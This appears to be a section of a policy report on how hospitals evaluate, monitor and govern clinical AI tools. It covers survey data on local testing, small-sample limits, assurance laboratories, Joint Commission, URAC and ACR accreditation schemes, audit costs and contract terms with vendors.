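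The federal report *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% tested for accuracy, 74% tested for bias and 79% monitored models after launch, but these percentages include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. The share that tested all or most of their models rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% for bias, and from 63% to 71% for accuracy. Comparing the 74% with the earlier study's 44% would therefore overstate the improvement in bias testing.

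At many of the remaining hospitals, the respondent did not know whether anyone had tested the models. The survey asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, yet 15% of respondents did not know about testing for accuracy, and 21% did not know about testing for bias. In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluation. Shared responsibility can bring in more expertise, but it can also lead each group to assume another has done the testing.

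The true position may be worse than these figures suggest. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and nobody verified their answers. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asks what share of models were evaluated on data from the respondent's "hospital or health system". A rural hospital could therefore count a test on patients at its parent system's city hospital. A year-long silent test and an afternoon spent reviewing old records could both count as evaluations.

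In the newest survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2025 answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that about two-thirds used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The study covers adoption and where the models came from, not local testing. But it suggests that hospitals have a lot to test, because those with any predictive uses reported about five of the seven on the survey's list.

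### Too few patients to tell

A small hospital may have too few cases to check a tool reliably, even with more money. Suppose a mental health service has 500 patients on its list, and 1% have a crisis in any 28-day period. It would take about four months to see 20 crises. If a tool flagged 14 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The service could not tell an excellent tool from a poor one with so few cases, however skilled its analysts were.

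Ten similar services that pooled their results would see 200 crises in the same period. If the tool flagged 140, the plausible range would narrow to between about 63% and 76%. But a pooled average can hide one service where the tool fails. The right threshold can also vary between services, as it did with Epic's revised sepsis model. Each service would still have to check its own data feed, threshold and number of flags, which it can do with far fewer patients.

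Hospitals can also pool reports of things that went wrong. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has opened its problem-reporting network to failures involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Staff at one hospital might mistake a fault that affects one patient in 5,000 for bad luck, but pooled reports from 50 hospitals could reveal a pattern. Staff have to recognise that the software was at fault before they can report it, so the network will receive more reports of broken screens than of plausible scores that were too low.

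### What regulators and vendors can see

A regulator can demand documents that a vendor would not show a customer, and its findings apply to every hospital. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval illustrates what a public body can find. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the pilot's first three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency was acting as the vendors' customer rather than their regulator, but few private customers have as much power. It did not announce the demands, so hospitals considering the same vendors could not learn from them.

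Regulators are less able to see what happens after installation. The Joint Commission (2025), the largest accreditor of American hospitals, warns that even a product the FDA has validated or approved can disrupt established work and lead to errors when a hospital integrates it. Regulators also cover only part of the market, since many tools supplied with health record software fall outside FDA review and hospitals' own models are often not covered by device law.

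A vendor can see much more than any single practice or hospital. When TPP discovered the QRISK2 fault, it could list the affected patients at 2,600 practices. A vendor can also compare hospitals, notice that a tool performs badly at three of them and fix it for everyone. But it has a commercial reason to choose tests that make its tool look good, and even an honest vendor may choose a convenient definition of the outcome, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. In the Medicare pilot, the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials, so a vendor that found its tool was denying too much care would lose money by correcting it.

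### The dispute over assurance laboratories

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2023) proposed shared laboratories that would test models on records from several health systems, compare performance between groups of patients and help hospitals monitor tools after launch. A hospital without data scientists could rely on the laboratories' reports, and a start-up without patient records could get evidence that buyers would trust. CHAI, the coalition behind the hospital model card, later drafted a framework for certifying such laboratories.

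Critics objected to who would run the network. CHAI's early members included the Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop AI. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress warned the FDA that such organisations would have a conflict of interest if they judged smaller competitors. Two serving federal officials had also co-written the proposal, and some critics saw the network as a regulator that Congress had never approved. The Trump administration has also been unsympathetic. In 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said publicly that CHAI did not speak for the department.

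The fear of capture is reasonable, because a large health system could set a test that its own models pass easily, or demand so much evidence that only large companies can afford to produce it. But large health systems also have most of the records and experts that a good laboratory needs, so excluding them would make the laboratories more independent but probably less competent. Better safeguards would be to have someone other than the vendor choose the laboratory, to bar laboratories from judging their owners' competitors, and to publish failures as well as passes.

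The EU's notified bodies, which also depend on fees from the companies they check, show why such safeguards matter. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits as well.

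Even a perfectly independent laboratory could not check how a tool works in each hospital. Longhurst, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Call for Artificial Intelligence Implementation Science Centers to Evaluate Clinical Effectiveness* that hospitals need to know whether a tool works in real care, which depends on the local setting. A laboratory can use its own datasets to measure how well a crisis model ranks patients, but it cannot discover that one trust's GP data arrive a day late or that a team opens its list only on Thursdays. Laboratories could reasonably take over the expensive statistical tests, especially comparisons between small groups of patients, but they should not issue a pass that hospitals treat as permission to skip local checks.

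### Accreditation schemes

Accreditors avoid some of this dispute because they judge how an organisation manages its tools, not whether a particular model is accurate. The most prominent scheme comes from a partnership that the Joint Commission and CHAI formed in June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025). The commission evaluates more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes, so its standards could spread quickly.

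The partners published guidance that September. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements:

- governance structures
- patient privacy
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA, summarises the practical advice on bias, which is to ask vendors for bias data and model cards, test tools on local data and repeat bias audits regularly. Getting bias data and model cards will become harder at the end of December, when health record vendors will no longer have a federal duty to supply such information.

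The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) says assessors review governance, data management, the reduction of risk and bias, the evaluation of tools, and transparency and training. The law firm Hooper Lundy stresses that the programme does not certify AI products. According to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026), the commission brought together more than 20 coalitions and expert groups before developing the original guidance. In Olsen's *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (2026), the commission's leaders say they designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

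Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the process in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked one AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data the network had used to evaluate it and its risk rating. The assessor then asked staff whether they used the tool, ignored it or did not know it existed.

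This method is sensible because a hospital can write an impressive policy in a week but cannot easily invent a year of test results and consistent accounts from nurses. However, the assessor sees only a sample of the tools, and a hospital could produce a complete file on a model that performs badly. This description of the method also comes from a successful applicant.

URAC, another American accreditor, launched a programme for health care AI in 2025. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, reports that the first three accreditations went in August 2026 to Guidehealth, which runs population health platforms, the AI company RediMinds and the specialty pharmacy business SandsRx, none of which is a hospital. The process led RediMinds to write formal rules on employees' use of unapproved AI and to restrict what they could type into public chatbots.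 Those rules protect data, but they do not show that any prediction is right.

The American College of Radiology has announced a third scheme, which will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Take-up of these schemes is low, so a patient in an American hospital cannot assume that any outside body has reviewed how the hospital manages risk tools.

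### What checking costs

Published cost figures differ widely in what they cover. The US health department expects to save $1.55 billion from the whole HTI-5 rule, not from dropping model cards alone. To judge whether dropping the cards saves the health system money, one would also have to subtract what hospitals spend to get the same facts themselves.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. In a supporting study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. An established device manufacturer already has such a system, but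 a start-up may not.

The Commission also expected organisations that use a high-risk system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These are averages across many industries, and overseeing a crisis tool could cost far more. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, even a hurried look at every flag took about 69 hours. If the tool ran every 28 days, the reviews would take about 890 hours a year and cost about €45,000 at €50 an hour.

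At least one team has measured how much work local testing takes. In *Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models at Stanford that identify patients who may be near the end of life. The work took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. The main obstacles to doing such audits routinely were poor demographic data and difficulty getting access to records.

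In Stanford's audit, Epic's model flagged only 20% of the general-ward patients whose deaths would not have surprised their clinicians. Stanford's own model flagged 69%, but it also flagged many more patients overall. At an assumed $100 an hour, the audit cost about $11,500. The delay may be a bigger problem than the money, because a vendor could release a new version of a model before the audit of the old one was finished. Stanford has unusually strong data science, so the same work would probably take a small hospital longer.

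The survey's response rate implies that about 4,400 hospitals are of the kind it covers, and about 3,100 of them use predictive AI. If each of those 3,100 repeated the Stanford audit once, the total cost would be about $36 million. Much of that would pay for hospitals to duplicate the same tasks, such as reading the vendor's documents and writing code to compare groups. A laboratory or a group of hospitals could do those tasks once and give every hospital a script to run on its own patients' data. Splitting the work this way seems better than leaving either side to do all of it.

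### Does assurance improve patients' outcomes?

No study appears to have shown that accrediting a hospital's use of AI, or having a laboratory approve its tools, improves patient outcomes. The schemes are too new for good evidence to exist.

Research on ordinary hospital accreditation gives little reason for confidence. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with hospitals that state inspectors had reviewed instead. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's standard for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions among medical patients, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better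 than those accredited by other private organizations. The study suggests that a more prestigious certificate adds little, but it does not show that outside review is useless, because both groups had passed some form of it.

The evidence for testing is better, though still indirect. The silent test of the kidney model presumably spared infants from decisions based on worthless predictions, but nobody has measured how often such tests prevent harm or delay a useful tool. Researchers could find out by offering free testing to hospitals in random order, then comparing missed cases and unnecessary treatment between hospitals that have received it and those still waiting. Until then, a hospital with a limited budget should probably spend it on a silent test before a certificate.

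### What a hospital can put in a contract

A purchase contract can give a hospital some of the power a regulator would otherwise have. The hospital should negotiate before it signs, because replacing a tool that staff already rely on is slow and expensive.

| Term | What it gives the hospital |
|---|---|
| The 31 source attributes, at purchase and with each update | A record of what the vendor promised |
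| A silent test before the full fee is due | A cheap way to leave if the tool fails locally |
| Every prediction, including those for unflagged patients, with the model version | The data needed to count missed cases |
| Notice of updates and the right to delay them | Time to test the new version |
| Prompt warning of faults found at any other customer | Knowledge of problems too rare to notice locally |
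| Separate permission before the vendor trains on patient data | A chance to check the legal ground |
| Freedom to share test results | Evidence that other hospitals can use |

Hospitals often want the contract to set a minimum level of performance, but they should first check that they could prove a breach. The service that saw 20 crises could not show that a tool had fallen below a promised sensitivity of 70%. A clause about the number of flags per week or the time between a note and an updated score would be easier to enforce. Alternatively, the vendor could report sensitivity across all its customers, and an outside auditor could confirm the figures.

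Hospitals also have to produce some evidence themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. Those records would help a hospital argue for a lower price or a correction when the contract comes up for renewal.

Small hospitals have much less power to get such terms. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* reports that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used tools from their record vendor in 2024. A small hospital that dislikes the vendor's terms can refuse the tool, but it can hardly threaten to replace its record system over one risk score. The vendor loses little by refusing the hospital's requests, and the hospital may not have a lawyer or analyst who knows what to ask for. Hackensack Meridian, by contrast, could show its assessor a long, extensively negotiated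 contract with one of its largest corporate partners.

Joint purchasing can reduce the gap. If 40 rural hospitals buy through one group, the vendor has more to lose, and the group needs only one lawyer and one team to run the silent test. In the EU, a hospital can start from model contract clauses that a Commission-supported group has written for public bodies buying AI, including a version for high-risk systems. The hospital then doesn't have to draft its own terms, although a vendor can still reject the clauses.
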